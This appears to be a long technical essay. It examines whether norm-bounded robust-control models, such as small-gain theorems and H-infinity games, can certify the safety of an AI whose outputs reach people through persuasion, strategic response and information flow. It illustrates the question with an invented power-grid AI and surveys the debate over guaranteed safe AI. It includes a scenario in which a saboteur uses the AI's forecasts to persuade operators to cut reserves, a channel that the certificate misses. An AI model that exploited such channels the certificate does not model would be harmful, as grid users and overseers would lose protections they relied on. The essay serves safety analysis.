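# Whether norm-bounded disturbance models can capture AI influence through persuasion, strategic response and information

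## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with machines and networks nobody can model exactly. It developed from the late 1970s onwards. Engineers set a limit on the size of whatever the model leaves out, then prove that the controller works for everything within that limit. For example, they might prove that an autopilot holds an aircraft steady in any gust up to a given speed. Some AI safety researchers would like such proofs for AI systems. It is less clear whether this method still works when an AI's outputs reach people, who may come to believe them, use them to their own advantage, or learn from them.

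*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" and defined such a system by three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof, called the certificate, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In weaker versions it produces only a bound on the probability of failure. Both results are about the model, so they depend heavily on what it covers. The definition requires the model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", to overapproximate them conservatively.

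To overapproximate is to use a model that permits everything that can really happen, plus some things that can't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, a co-author of the paper it defends, gives the example of a model in which a temperature stays below 50. This claim leaves the exact temperature open but can still be true, and if it is, a proof that relies on it also holds for the real system.

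### The terms, on an invented power grid

Suppose an AI balances a regional power grid. Every few seconds it sends set-points, which are numerical instructions on how much power to produce or store, to generators and batteries. Each morning it also sends a written forecast of the day's supply and demand to the people who operate the grid and to the traders who buy and sell power on it. The specification is that the grid's frequency, nominally 50 hertz, never strays by more than 0.2 hertz. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

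Demand runs at about 10,000 megawatts, and the AI's estimate of it is never off by more than 2%, or 200 megawatts. That error is a signal, meaning a quantity that varies over time. It is also a disturbance, because it enters the modelled system from outside and the model specifies only how large it can be.

A norm is a rule that measures the size of a whole signal with a single non-negative number. One common norm takes the signal's peak. Another measures its total energy, roughly the square of the signal added up over time. An error of 200 megawatts that lasts all day has the same peak as one that lasts an hour, but 24 times the energy. The engineers use the peak to define their uncertainty set, which is the collection of disturbances that the guarantee must withstand. The set contains every error signal that never exceeds 200 megawatts, whatever its shape, and the engineers attach no probabilities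 to these signals.

The remaining term is the gain, the largest ratio of output size to input size a system can produce. Suppose the engineers have shown that the controlled grid has a gain of 0.0005 hertz per megawatt. A 200-megawatt error then moves the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz, and the certificate follows. The grid could absorb a 400-megawatt error before the frequency hit its limit, which leaves a margin of 200 megawatts for things the engineers didn't think of.

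The forecast doesn't fit this picture as easily, because it is text and affects how many megawatts flow only when someone reads it and acts. Control engineers would treat the link between the text and the megawatts as an operator. Here it is called the reaction operator, the unknown rule by which the environment turns the AI's outputs into responses. The readers' response depends on what the AI wrote that morning, whereas the demand error is assumed not to.

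### Three channels

Persuasion changes what people want or believe. Suppose that all winter the forecast describes spare generating capacity as a waste of money. It gives the operators no new facts about the grid, but by spring they agree and hold less capacity in reserve.

Persuasion doesn't require words, either. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, counts recommender systems as nonverbal persuaders and argues that nearly anything might persuade somebody of something. A ban on persuasive AI would therefore have to cover a large share of all AI or leave many loopholes.

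In a strategic response, people change what they do to serve their own interests. Suppose the owner of a gas plant notices that the AI calls for extra power whenever reserves run low, so she holds back output in the morning and sells it at a higher price at noon. Her goal is still to make money, and no one persuaded her to act differently. She also didn't need to read the forecast, because she could infer enough from the set-points. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar case when they argue against relying on road tests. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, a safety record from before the change is no longer a reliable guide to how safe the cars are.

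Information flow changes what people know. For example, the forecast might include an accurate notice that a transmission line will be down for repairs on Thursday. A factory manager who reads it could move a production run to Wednesday, and a saboteur could learn which day the grid is weakest.

Persuasion, strategic response and information flow are not sharply separated, and one sentence of a forecast can work through all three. In "Bayesian persuasion", a framework due to Kamenica and Gentzkow that economists and control theorists use, a sender decides what a receiver gets to observe and the receiver then updates rationally. The receiver's aims and way of reasoning never change, so this report classes the framework as information flow despite its name. *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives* (Sayin, 2019) applies it to sensors in control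 systems that may come under attack.

Averaged over the possible messages, the receiver's belief afterwards must equal her belief beforehand. This constraint still allows a single message to change her belief a lot. For example, a forecast could raise a trader's estimate of the chance of a shortage from 20% to 80% one day in four and lower it to zero on the other days. Her average estimate is still 20%, but she buys everything she can on the days it rises to 80%.

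### The argument

No published source seems to state the argument in terms of norms. The version below uses the vocabulary of robust control to reconstruct a worry that critics of guaranteed-safe AI have expressed in other words.

1. A certificate needs a bound on whatever its world model omits.
2. Robust control supplies that bound as a size, or as a gain, in a norm that the engineers fix in advance.
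3. Effects that pass through persuasion, strategic response or information flow have no such bound in terms of the AI's output.
4. A bound wide enough to hold those effects would make the guarantee vacuous: formally valid, but either ruling out nothing of interest or such that only an inactive system could meet it.

Therefore norm-bounded models cannot support a certificate for an AI while these channels are open.

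Premise 1 is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues require, although they qualify the requirement with "if feasible". They also show that the bound can take a looser form. If there is reason to think the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved over n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per day, that comes to about 69% over a year. This is too low for running a power grid, but it does bound the model's error without using a norm.

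That example also shows the scope of premise 2. The premise fairly describes the main tradition in robust control, but there are others, including probabilistic ones. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI doesn't mention norms, and its proponents suggest modelling human behaviour with nondeterminism, which means treating a quantity as any member of a set, with no probabilities attached. So even if the argument is sound, it applies only to norm-bounded models, and extending it to guaranteed-safe AI as a whole would take further work.

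The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is false if read literally. The people who read the forecast can't take more load off the grid than there is, so their reactions are bounded in the peak norm at about 10,000 megawatts. This bound is too large to be useful, because multiplying it by the gain gives a possible frequency change of 5 hertz, 25 times what the specification allows (a real grid would have blacked out long before). Premise 3 therefore has to mean that there is no *useful* bound, and it needs premise 4 to deal with the useless ones. For this grid, the two premises together mean that nobody can show that reactions to the AI's outputs will stay within the 200 megawatts of slack.

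Someone who rejects premise 3 could try to establish such a ceiling directly, from data on how traders behave or from rules that limit how much they can trade in an hour. Alternatively, they could bound the ratio of the reaction to the output that caused it, instead of the reaction itself, so that a small output can only ever cause a proportionately small response. The small-gain theorem turns bounds on these ratios, or gains, into a guarantee when their product around the feedback loop is less than one. But this requires a measure of the output's size. That is easy for set-points, which are already numbers, but it is much harder to define the size of a paragraph in a way that relates to its effect on a trader.

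### Who holds something like it, and who resists

Andrew Dickson probably comes nearest. His essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes and answers, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, so any guarantee about an AI in the physical world will be a guarantee about a rough approximation of that world. In the passage closest to premise 3, he argues that to prove a chatbot's reply can't be used to misinform, the modeller would have to know what the recipient will do with it. The recipient might post it online, work it into a political speech, or email it to a stranger. It isn't clear whose minds the model would have to include. Dickson adds that true statements and authentic photographs can mislead when someone presents them out of context, so inspecting the reply isn't enough to rule out misuse.

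This supports premise 3 only in part, because Dickson's objection is to *precise* modelling. The same limit applies to *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion in which a contributor objects that an AI's interactions with the outside world cannot be completely measured. An overapproximation requires neither precise modelling nor complete measurement. It doesn't have to predict what a trader will do, as long as what she does falls inside the set. Ammann makes this reply, and it seems right as an answer to the demand for precision. The dispute then moves to premise 4, and to whether the set is still small enough to prove anything with.

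Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the draft of the guaranteed-safe AI paper and was offered co-authorship, calls it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous sound (over)approximations are feasible" in a comment under Ammann's post. The comment is short and offers little argument beyond the lack of a working demonstration, though he says he would love to see one. Another commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. One reader suggested that people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits, for some N that nobody yet knows. This suggestion at least has the right form, a bound on the AI's output fixed in advance, but it assumes the link between the length of a message and the harm it can do, which was the point in question.

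Wei Dai had raised a similar problem with David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, who writes online as davidad. Dalrymple's earlier plan combined a penalty on "divergence" with a high degree of Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty without probabilities) about human decisions. Wei Dai pointed out that everything an AI does to reach its goals has butterfly effects on the future, and asked how the system would distinguish these effects, which it must permit, from propaganda, which it must forbid.

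Part of davidad's answer, given in a different exchange (*All of davidad's Comments + Replies*), is to close the channel. He finds it plausible that, until someone solves value alignment in an ambitious sense, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals in the world that people agreed on beforehand. This would still allow some valuable tasks, and his example is a robot that installs solar panels and talks to people only from a highly structured script. Joe Collman replied that this only stops a malicious superintelligence from manipulating minds *directly*. Either way, the proposal doesn't contradict the argument's conclusion, which applies only while the channels are open.

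Ammann concedes something similar, saying that the approach suits domains with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids, but poorly suits chatbots and problems that depend on individual behavior that doesn't average out across many people. The hypothetical grid AI's set-points belong to the first group and its forecast to the second. Dropping the forecast and certifying the rest would help with persuasion and information, but the owner of the gas plant would still respond to the set-points.

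Control researchers who work with people in the loop don't agree with one another either. In *Controllability of Social Networks and the Strategic Use of Random Information* (2018), the fundamental difference between controlling a social network and controlling any other complex system is that people observe and judge attempts to control them, and may react against measures they find unfair. The paper looks for heuristics that shift a population from a bad course to a better one, which is a weaker goal than steering it to an exact state and, though useful, doesn't provide a certificate.

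*Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis, is more optimistic. It includes the robot's uncertainty about a person's intentions in a robust safe controller, even when several quite different intentions are possible. It also treats influence as something a robot can use deliberately to make people safer around it.

The most direct challenge from within control theory is *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026). Earlier work on robust games added an outside disturbance to each player's dynamics. This paper instead protects each player against uncertainty about what the other players will do, and describes that as a fundamentally different formulation, which supports the view that reactions aren't just more disturbance. But it also shows that Nash equilibrium, where each player responds optimally to the others, and H-infinity control, the standard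 worst-case method for norm-bounded disturbances, are both limits of one family of problems with two adjustable parameters. In that setting, changing the parameters leads continuously from a strategic trader to an impersonal disturbance. However, the players choose from continuous ranges of actions, which fits a bid in megawatts much better than a written forecast.

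## External disturbances, reactions and the small-gain condition

Premise 2 describes robust control fairly, but the two kinds of bound it mentions, on size and on gain, make different assumptions. A limit on size suits disturbances the AI doesn't affect, such as the weather. People's responses to a forecast call for a limit on gain, which lets the part of the world left out of the model respond to the AI in any way, as long as the response is no larger than a fixed multiple of what prompted it. Control theorists have had a theorem for this case, the small-gain theorem, since the 1960s.

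### Norms and gains

Write the error in the AI's estimate of demand as a sequence of numbers, e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, one for each time step. Its two most common norms are

peak norm: ‖e‖ = the largest value of |eₜ|

energy norm: ‖e‖ = √(e₀² + e₁² + e₂² + …)

Because of the square root, doubling every error doubles the norm. A 200-megawatt error that never ends has an infinite energy norm but a peak norm of 200 megawatts. *Robust Online Convex Optimization for Disturbance Rejection* (Lai and Seiler, 2024) defines a family of norms that includes both, and its main stability theorem holds for every norm in the family.

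A system's gain is the largest value of ‖output‖ / ‖input‖ over all nonzero inputs, and it depends on the choice of norm. Gains are useful because multiplying them gives an upper bound on the combined gain of systems in a row. If one system can at most double a signal and the next can at most triple it, together they can make it at most six times as large. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) notes that repeating this step covers loops of three or more components. Analyzing a loop that runs from the AI to traders, then to plant owners and back to the AI therefore requires only three gains, one for each component.

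Some measures of size don't multiply in this way. One is the "G-norm", which is used in research on the stability of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid. Stoorvogel, Lotfifard and Saberi (2025) reviewed more than a hundred papers on the subject in *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources*, and they point out that results based on the G-norm therefore don't follow from the standard theorem.

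### A disturbance and a reaction in one equation

Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, study a system that contains both a disturbance and a reaction operator:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + Δₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) + fₜ

Here xₜ is the state of the system at time t, uₜ is the controller's instruction, and the matrices A and B describe the system's ordinary linear behaviour. The disturbance fₜ comes from outside the system, while Δₜ is a function that maps the system's whole history to a response. Chen and colleagues treat the responses as adversarial and assume only that, up to any time, their energy norm is at most h times the energy norm of the states.

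The intended application is unmodelled physics, but the mathematics would also cover a trader who remembers every forecast and looks for patterns in them. It depends only on the size of her response relative to the size of the input, not on her motives.

A disturbance w satisfies ‖w‖ ≤ d, and a reaction operator Δ satisfies ‖Δ(y)‖ ≤ g‖y‖. The limit d stays the same whatever the AI does, but the limit on the reaction grows and shrinks with the signal y that people react to. Lai and Seiler explain that if the model is exact and the controller stabilises it, a bounded disturbance can't make any signal grow without limit, however long it lasts. Even a small error in the model can, because its effect depends on signals that it helps to create.

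The whole result then depends on the real reaction having a gain of at most g. Lai and Seiler explicitly assume this of the true system, and no theorem in this area can verify it.

### The small-gain theorem

In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) proved that a feedback loop keeps its signals bounded if its loop gain is less than one. His proof doesn't require the components to be linear or to behave the same way over time, which matters here because people's behavior is neither linear nor constant.

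The core of the proof is short. Let y be the total error in the AI's estimate, w the part that comes from outside, and R(y) the part that comes back after one trip around the loop, in which the AI publishes, traders respond and the AI revises. If the loop gain is g, then

y = w + R(y)

‖y‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + ‖R(y)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + g‖y‖

(1 − g)‖y‖ ≤ ‖w‖

‖y‖ ≤ ‖w‖ / (1 − g)

The second line holds because the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The last line divides by 1 − g, so g must be less than one.

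This argument has a gap, because subtracting g‖y‖ from both sides is valid only if ‖y‖ is finite, which the proof is supposed to show. Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, describe how Zames avoided the problem by allowing for unstable signals from the start and showing that the feedback stabilises them. In practice this means cutting every signal off at some time T, before which it is finite. The same bound then holds for every T, and so for the whole signal.

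Suppose traders on the grid buy up to 2 extra megawatts for each megawatt by which the forecast overstates demand. The AI takes these purchases as a sign of real demand and raises its next estimate by 0.25 megawatts for each megawatt bought, so the loop gain is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If it raised its estimate by 0.45 or 0.55 megawatts instead, the loop gain would be 0.9 or 1.1. Suppose also that the AI's own error is 200 megawatts in the same direction every day, and that traders affect the grid only through the AI's estimate. For these three loop gains, the total error in megawatts would develop as follows.

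| Loop gain | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 200 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 380 | 542 | 1,303 | 2,000 |
| 1.1 | 200 | 420 | 662 | 3,187 | no limit |

A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the error, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1.1, the error passes 10,000 megawatts, the whole region's demand, on day 19. The model stops being realistic before then, because real traders would run out of money or electricity, but the grid would be in trouble much earlier.

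The specification is stricter than the theorem's condition. The grid can absorb 400 megawatts before its frequency leaves the permitted range, so a loop gain of 0.9 violates the specification on day 3, even though the loop is stable. The certificate for this grid requires a loop gain of 0.5 or less.

The engineers can control how the AI responds to traders, even though they can't control how traders respond. Lai and Seiler take a similar approach with a controller that keeps learning while it runs. At each update, they cap the gain of the learned part so that the whole loop stays stable. If traders' gain is at most 2, the grid's engineers could lower the AI's response to purchases from 0.25 to 0.1. The loop gain would fall to 0.2, and the total error would never exceed 250 megawatts, but the AI would learn less from the market. The method also needs some upper limit on the traders' gain,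 because without one, no positive response from the AI would be small enough to guarantee stability.

### When a loop gain above one is harmless

The small-gain condition is sufficient for safety, but a loop that violates it may still be safe. This is because a gain measures only how large a reaction can be, not its direction or timing.

Suppose traders gradually offset the AI's error during the day, until they offset 2 megawatts for each megawatt of error that remains. The loop gain is 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error stays bounded. But the error still settles at about 67 megawatts, a third of the original 200, because that is where it equals 200 minus twice itself. If the same traders acted only once a day, on the previous day's error, they would overshoot by more each time, and the error would be 200 megawatts on the first day, then −200, 600 and −1,000.

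Whether the small-gain condition is stricter than necessary therefore depends on what else the engineers know. Stoorvogel and colleagues criticise papers that apply it to an inverter and a grid when both are already known, because engineers can check directly whether that system is stable. But they add that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the system must be stable with *every* component whose norm is below one.

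Shukla and Bamieh (2024), in *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems*, show that whenever the small-gain condition fails for a linear system, they can construct a reaction within the permitted gain that destabilises the loop. Often a delay is enough, because a delayed signal with the right strength and timing keeps an oscillation going. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves a similar result for nonlinear, time-varying reactions, using a modified definition of gain.

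If the engineers know only the traders' gain, they can't do much better than the small-gain condition. The worst reaction it guards against may be one that no real trader would have, but the engineers need to know more about traders to rule it out.

Stoorvogel and colleagues recommend putting as much of this prior knowledge as possible into the model. For example, the limit on a reaction can depend on how fast the signal varies. Traders can't follow fluctuations that last a second, so their permitted gain could be close to zero for fast signals and larger for slow ones. The model can also assume that a component is passive, meaning that it supplies no energy of its own.

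Knowing which reaction responds to which signal also helps. Suppose traders buy up to 10 megawatts for each dollar the price rises, and each megawatt they buy raises the price by up to one cent. A trip around this loop multiplies a change by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is well below one. But engineers often combine a system's unknown reactions into one block, whose gain is the largest of the individual gains. Here that gain is 10, so the loop fails the test.

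If prices are instead counted in units of five cents, traders buy up to 0.5 megawatts per unit, and each megawatt raises the price by up to 0.2 units. The largest gain is now 0.5, so the loop passes the test, although the market has not changed. Lai and Seiler's scaled version of the theorem guarantees stability if at least one choice of such scaling factors passes the test.

Chen and colleagues study a controller that must first learn how an unknown system behaves. With the plain small-gain theorem, the largest reaction they can prove it tolerates shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions of the system. Their own algorithm tolerates a reaction of up to 1/(12√n) times the size of the state in n dimensions, provided that the controller can act on every dimension directly. For 100 dimensions, that is a little under 1%. However, the factor by which a disturbance may grow is still exponential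 in the number of dimensions, which earlier work shows is unavoidable, so in a large system the bound on the damage could be too high to be useful.

### What premise 3 should claim

The grid's 10,000-megawatt ceiling on reactions already contradicts a literal reading of premise 3. The same goes for any outcome that has a maximum, and a definition that Chaffey and colleagues use makes this easy to see. They call an operator H bounded if there are constants γ and β such that, for every input u,

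‖H(u)‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + β

The gain is the smallest γ for which the inequality holds, and β is the offset. The offset allows for a response when the input is zero, as when traders trade on a day without a forecast. If the response cannot exceed a maximum M, the inequality holds with a gain of zero and an offset of M. This applies to persuasion as well as trading, because the share of operators who think spare capacity is a waste of money cannot exceed 100%, however persuasive the forecast is.

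This reasoning works in the peak norm. In the energy norm, a response that stays at its maximum forever has infinite size, so it is valid only over a fixed period. Over T time steps, the offset is M√T.

With an offset, the derivation of the small-gain theorem ends in

‖y‖ ≤ (‖w‖ + β) / (1 − g)

where g and β now belong to the whole trip around the loop. The offset simply adds to the disturbance. Engineers can therefore always treat a reaction with a maximum as a disturbance of that size, but in doing so they give up any knowledge that small outputs cause only small reactions.

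For the grid, this total must not exceed 400 megawatts. With a disturbance of 200 megawatts, the condition becomes β ≤ 200 − 400g, so each 0.1 increase in loop gain lowers the largest allowed offset by 40 megawatts. A loop gain of 0.2 and an offset of 100 megawatts would be acceptable, since the total error would be at most 375 megawatts. An offset of 10,000 megawatts would violate the condition even with a loop gain of zero.

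A useful bound, which premise 3 rules out, is therefore a gain and an offset that together fit within the safety margin. Whether anyone can establish such a bound depends on how people behave and how much slack the system has, so the premise could be true of one AI and false of another.

### Reactions that jump

Suppose a trader buys 100 megawatts whenever the forecast shows a shortfall of more than 500 megawatts, and nothing otherwise. Her purchases never exceed 100 megawatts. They also never exceed 0.2 times the forecast shortfall, so her gain is at most 0.2, with no offset.

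Her incremental gain is infinite. Incremental gain is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input that caused it:

the largest value of ‖H(u₁) − H(u₂)‖ / ‖u₁ − u₂‖, over all pairs of different inputs

Forecasts of 499 and 501 megawatts differ by 2 and lead to purchases that differ by 100, a ratio of 50. Forecasts of 499.99 and 500.01 give a ratio of 5,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the forecasts get closer to each other. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) notes more generally that a finite gain doesn't guarantee a finite incremental gain.

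The frequency specification needs only the ordinary gain, so the jump alone doesn't rule out a certificate. The jump does affect how predictable the loop is, though. Chaffey and colleagues prove that a loop has exactly one solution for each input if the product of the incremental gains around it is below one. They argue that each trip around the loop brings any two candidate solutions closer together, until they coincide.

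With the threshold trader, there can be two solutions. Suppose the underlying shortfall is 490 megawatts and, as before, the AI adds a quarter of her purchases to its estimate. If the AI forecasts 490, she buys nothing and the forecast is correct. If it forecasts 515, she buys 100 megawatts and the estimate rises by 25 to 515, so that forecast is consistent too. Work on performative prediction, where a forecast changes what it forecasts, rules out such jumps in a population's data by assuming a bound called sensitivity.

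The jump also limits what engineers can learn from tests. If they test a forecast of 499 megawatts, they learn almost nothing about how the trader will react to 501, beyond the ceiling they already had.

Control theorists disagree about how much this matters. Zames wanted stability to include continuity, so that outputs aren't "critically sensitive to small changes in inputs". *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) recounts that he gave two versions of each of his theorems, the stronger of which concerns incremental gain. *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals* (2024) argues that a system can be insensitive to noise without a finite incremental gain. It shows that if a system has a finite ordinary gain and its other inputs have finite energy, weak noise produces only a weak output. This is reassuring for a shortfall forecast that is usually near zero, but less so for one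 that stays near 500 for weeks, because an error of one megawatt can then move the trader by 100.

The incremental condition also requires the incremental ratio to stay below one by a fixed margin. Chaffey and colleagues give an example of a response that closely follows small signals and levels off for large ones. This ratio is below one for every pair of inputs but gets arbitrarily close to one, and the closed loop has infinite incremental gain. In that loop, an input of 0.001 produces an output of about 0.14, and making the input a thousand times smaller only reduces the output to about 0.014.

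### Gains that depend on size

A single number crudely describes people who respond in proportion to small errors but can't do so for large ones. Suppose the traders' reaction, measured after a full trip around the loop, is at most 0.4 times the error and can't exceed 100 megawatts because of their credit limits. For a disturbance of 10 megawatts, the proportional limit gives a total error of at most 17 megawatts, while the credit limit gives a bound of 110. For a disturbance of 200 megawatts, the credit limit gives the better bound, 300 megawatts instead of 333. One description that gives the better bound in both cases would be convenient.

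Input-to-state stability allows this by replacing the constant gain with a function. In the definition that Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, gives, a system has this property if its state x always satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the peak norm of the input. The first term, in which β is now a function, limits the effect of the starting state x₀ and fades over time. The function γ starts at zero and rises with the size of the input, but it may rise very slowly for large inputs. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) proved a small-gain theorem for systems of this kind. Roughly, a signal of any size must come back smaller after one trip around the loop, and a "practical" version of the property tolerates a constant offset.

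Sontag's theory is mainly about whether a suitable γ exists, not what its values are. One advantage is that the answer stays the same when the same quantities are measured on a different, even nonlinear, scale. But engineers need the values to check that a grid's frequency will stay within 0.2 hertz of its target.

The choice of norm also matters. Sontag gives the example of a quantity x that changes at the rate −arctan(x) + u, where u is the input. The arctan term pulls x back toward zero, but with a strength that never exceeds about 1.57. A constant input of 2 is stronger than that, so x grows forever even though the input is bounded. If the input's magnitude adds up to a finite total over time, x stays bounded.

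The operators who read all winter that spare capacity wastes money might behave like this if habit and training pull them back towards caution with only limited strength. A limit on each forecast's persuasiveness would then protect them only if it were below that strength. Otherwise the engineers would have to limit the total persuasion over the winter.

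## Adversaries who choose the worst disturbance

Premise 3 seems most plausible when the person reacting to the AI is hostile. A saboteur who studies the forecast will time her attack to do as much damage as possible, and nobody can predict what she will think of. But a worst-case guarantee doesn't require that prediction. The grid's certificate covers every demand error of up to 200 megawatts, including the most damaging one, whether the weather or a saboteur causes it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite hostile users as a reason to seek guarantees rather than rely on tests, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

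Control theorists sometimes design controllers by imagining an opponent who picks the worst disturbance, so hostile intent alone is no objection to a norm-bounded model.

### H-infinity control as a game

In such a design, the controller minimises an objective function and the disturbance maximises it. Başar and Bernhard (2008) write in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* that researchers recognised this as a game theory problem in the 1960s, but the theory of games that unfold over time was not developed enough to provide general methods. Mannini and Rawlings (2026) recount in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* that interest revived in the 1980s, when Zames recast the problem as minimising a gain. This led to H-infinity control.

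Let w be the disturbance, and let z collect everything the engineers want to keep small, such as imbalances on the grid and the corrections that the AI makes. The engineers choose a number γ and imagine a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Frazzoli (2011), in *H∞ Synthesis*, writes the stakes as

‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖²

where both norms are energy norms. The opponent earns the damage she does and pays γ² for each unit of energy she uses. If the controller can keep the total at or below zero when the system starts at rest, then for every disturbance of finite energy

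‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖

A two-hour game shows where γ comes from. Suppose an opponent pushes a balanced grid off by w₁ megawatts in the first hour. The AI then makes a correction u, and the opponent sees it before pushing by another w₂. The imbalance is x₁ = w₁ after the first hour and x₂ = x₁ + u + w₂ after the second. Corrections also cost money, so the damage is x₁² + u² + x₂².

The solution works backwards. In the second hour, the opponent's best push is (x₁ + u)/(γ² − 1), provided that γ is above 1. The AI anticipates this, and its best correction removes a fraction γ²/(2γ² − 1) of x₁. With both choices filled in, the opponent's profit over the two hours is

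w₁² × (1 + γ²/(2γ² − 1) − γ²)

which is zero or less when γ² is at least 1 + 1/√2, so the smallest γ the AI can guarantee is about 1.31. To achieve it, the AI corrects 71% of the first hour's imbalance. If it made no corrections, the smallest γ would be 1.62.

If the opponent's energy budget limits the energy norm of her two pushes to 100 megawatts, this ratio means that ‖z‖ is at most 131 megawatts. The worst she can do is push by 92 megawatts and then by 38. Pushing by 60 and then by 80 also uses the whole budget, but ‖z‖ is then only 122. This guarantee holds even though she knows the AI's rule and moves after it in the second hour, and the calculation doesn't use her goals.

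With γ below 1.31, each push would add more to the adversary's objective than the energy penalty subtracts, so she could increase her objective without limit. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* describes the same kind of threshold for H-infinity problems in general, where the worst case is finite only if the penalty on the opponent's energy is large enough.

The paper also reports a simulation in which two players steer a system together, and the second player's actions contain a random error that the first doesn't expect. A strongly cautious strategy lowered the first player's cost in bad runs, from 43.7 to 33.0 at the 95th percentile, but raised it in good runs, from 0.07 to 0.65 at the 5th percentile. A grid AI that treated every trader as a saboteur would likewise perform worse when no one was trying to sabotage it, which would be most of the time.

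### Checking every way people might behave

Dalrymple and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to people by modelling their behaviour as nondeterministic. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. Instead, the world model can give each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every combination of one behaviour per person.

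Suppose 40 traders use the grid's market, and the exchange blocks any trade that would move a trader more than 5 megawatts from her usual position. Even if each trader had only three possible behaviours, there would be about 12 quintillion combinations, too many to check individually. But the verifier can add up the limits to show that the traders can together shift the balance by at most 200 megawatts. This is exactly the grid's slack, so the certificate holds even if all 40 conspire to cause a blackout. The engineers need to trust the exchange's software to enforce the limit, but they don't need to know what the traders want.

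This is a strong reply to premise 3, and it applies to persuasion as well as strategy. Even if the forecast persuades a trader to panic, she can't move more than 5 megawatts.

The reply is weaker where no software enforces the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and they expect one system to mix several ranks. Engineers might model sensors at the highest rank, where a specification must hold in all possible worlds, but they concede that this rigour won't be available for social phenomena. A certificate that depends on models of both sensors and people can't be more reliable than its model of the people. Leaving the set of human behaviours unrestricted would avoid having to justify a limit, but then it would usually be impossible to prove any guarantee.

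### What the budget assumes

A budget of 100 megawatts is an assumption about the opponent, and nothing in the game supports it. The form of the budget is also an assumption. Mannini and Rawlings distinguish a signal bound, which limits the disturbance's total energy over the whole period, from a stage bound, which limits it separately at each step. Under a signal bound, an opponent can save her energy for the worst moment. A demand error of 200 megawatts in every hour of a day has the same energy norm as a disturbance of about 980 megawatts in a single hour, so a signal bound that allows the first also allows the second. If the hourly error lasts a year, the equivalent single-hour disturbance is about 18,700 megawatts.

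An energy limit also fits people poorly. In the two-hour game, an opponent with a limit of 100 megawatts who pushes by 60 in one hour can still push by 80 in the other, because energy adds up in squares. A trader's spending adds up directly. Engineers can still convert one limit into the other, since a trader who can afford 100 megawatt-hours in total can't exceed an energy norm of 100 megawatts over hourly steps. But they have to know her finances, and she may raise her spending limit by borrowing.

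The budget may also depend on the AI. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* points out that an agent that changes its own behaviour also changes its uncertainty about the other players. If the grid AI adopts set-points that are easy to exploit, more traders may enter the market and bring more capital, out of self-interest and without any hostility. The inequality ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ would still hold for the modelled system, but a limit on ‖w‖ that the engineers measured under the old policy might not.

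An opponent can also stay within her budget and act through a channel the model lacks. In the linear system that Mannini and Rawlings study, a matrix G determines which parts of the state the disturbance w can push. Their solution assumes that w can push only in directions where the controller can push back. G and the system's other matrices are fixed, so no choice of w can change how the grid responds to a push.

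Persuasion can change the gain itself. Suppose the grid's gain of 0.0005 hertz per megawatt depends on how much spare capacity the operators keep ready. A saboteur who wants a blackout feeds the AI misleading data, and its winter forecasts persuade the operators to keep less capacity ready. By spring the gain has risen to 0.001. The grid can now absorb only 200 megawatts instead of 400, and the ordinary demand error uses up all 200. In the model, the saboteur's disturbance is zero because she has added no megawatts.

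The engineers could add a range of gains to the model once they thought of this attack, but it is hard to know whether they have thought of every such channel. A wider budget for w does not make up for a missing channel, because it only allows larger pushes through channels already in the model.

### Regret against an opponent who reacts

Guarding against the worst case can hurt performance, so some researchers ask for a weaker guarantee that compares the system with an alternative. The gap between the system's total loss and the alternative's is called regret. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average gap shrinks towards zero, and the system has in that sense learned to do as well as the alternative. This comparison is much harder to interpret when an opponent reacts to what the system does.

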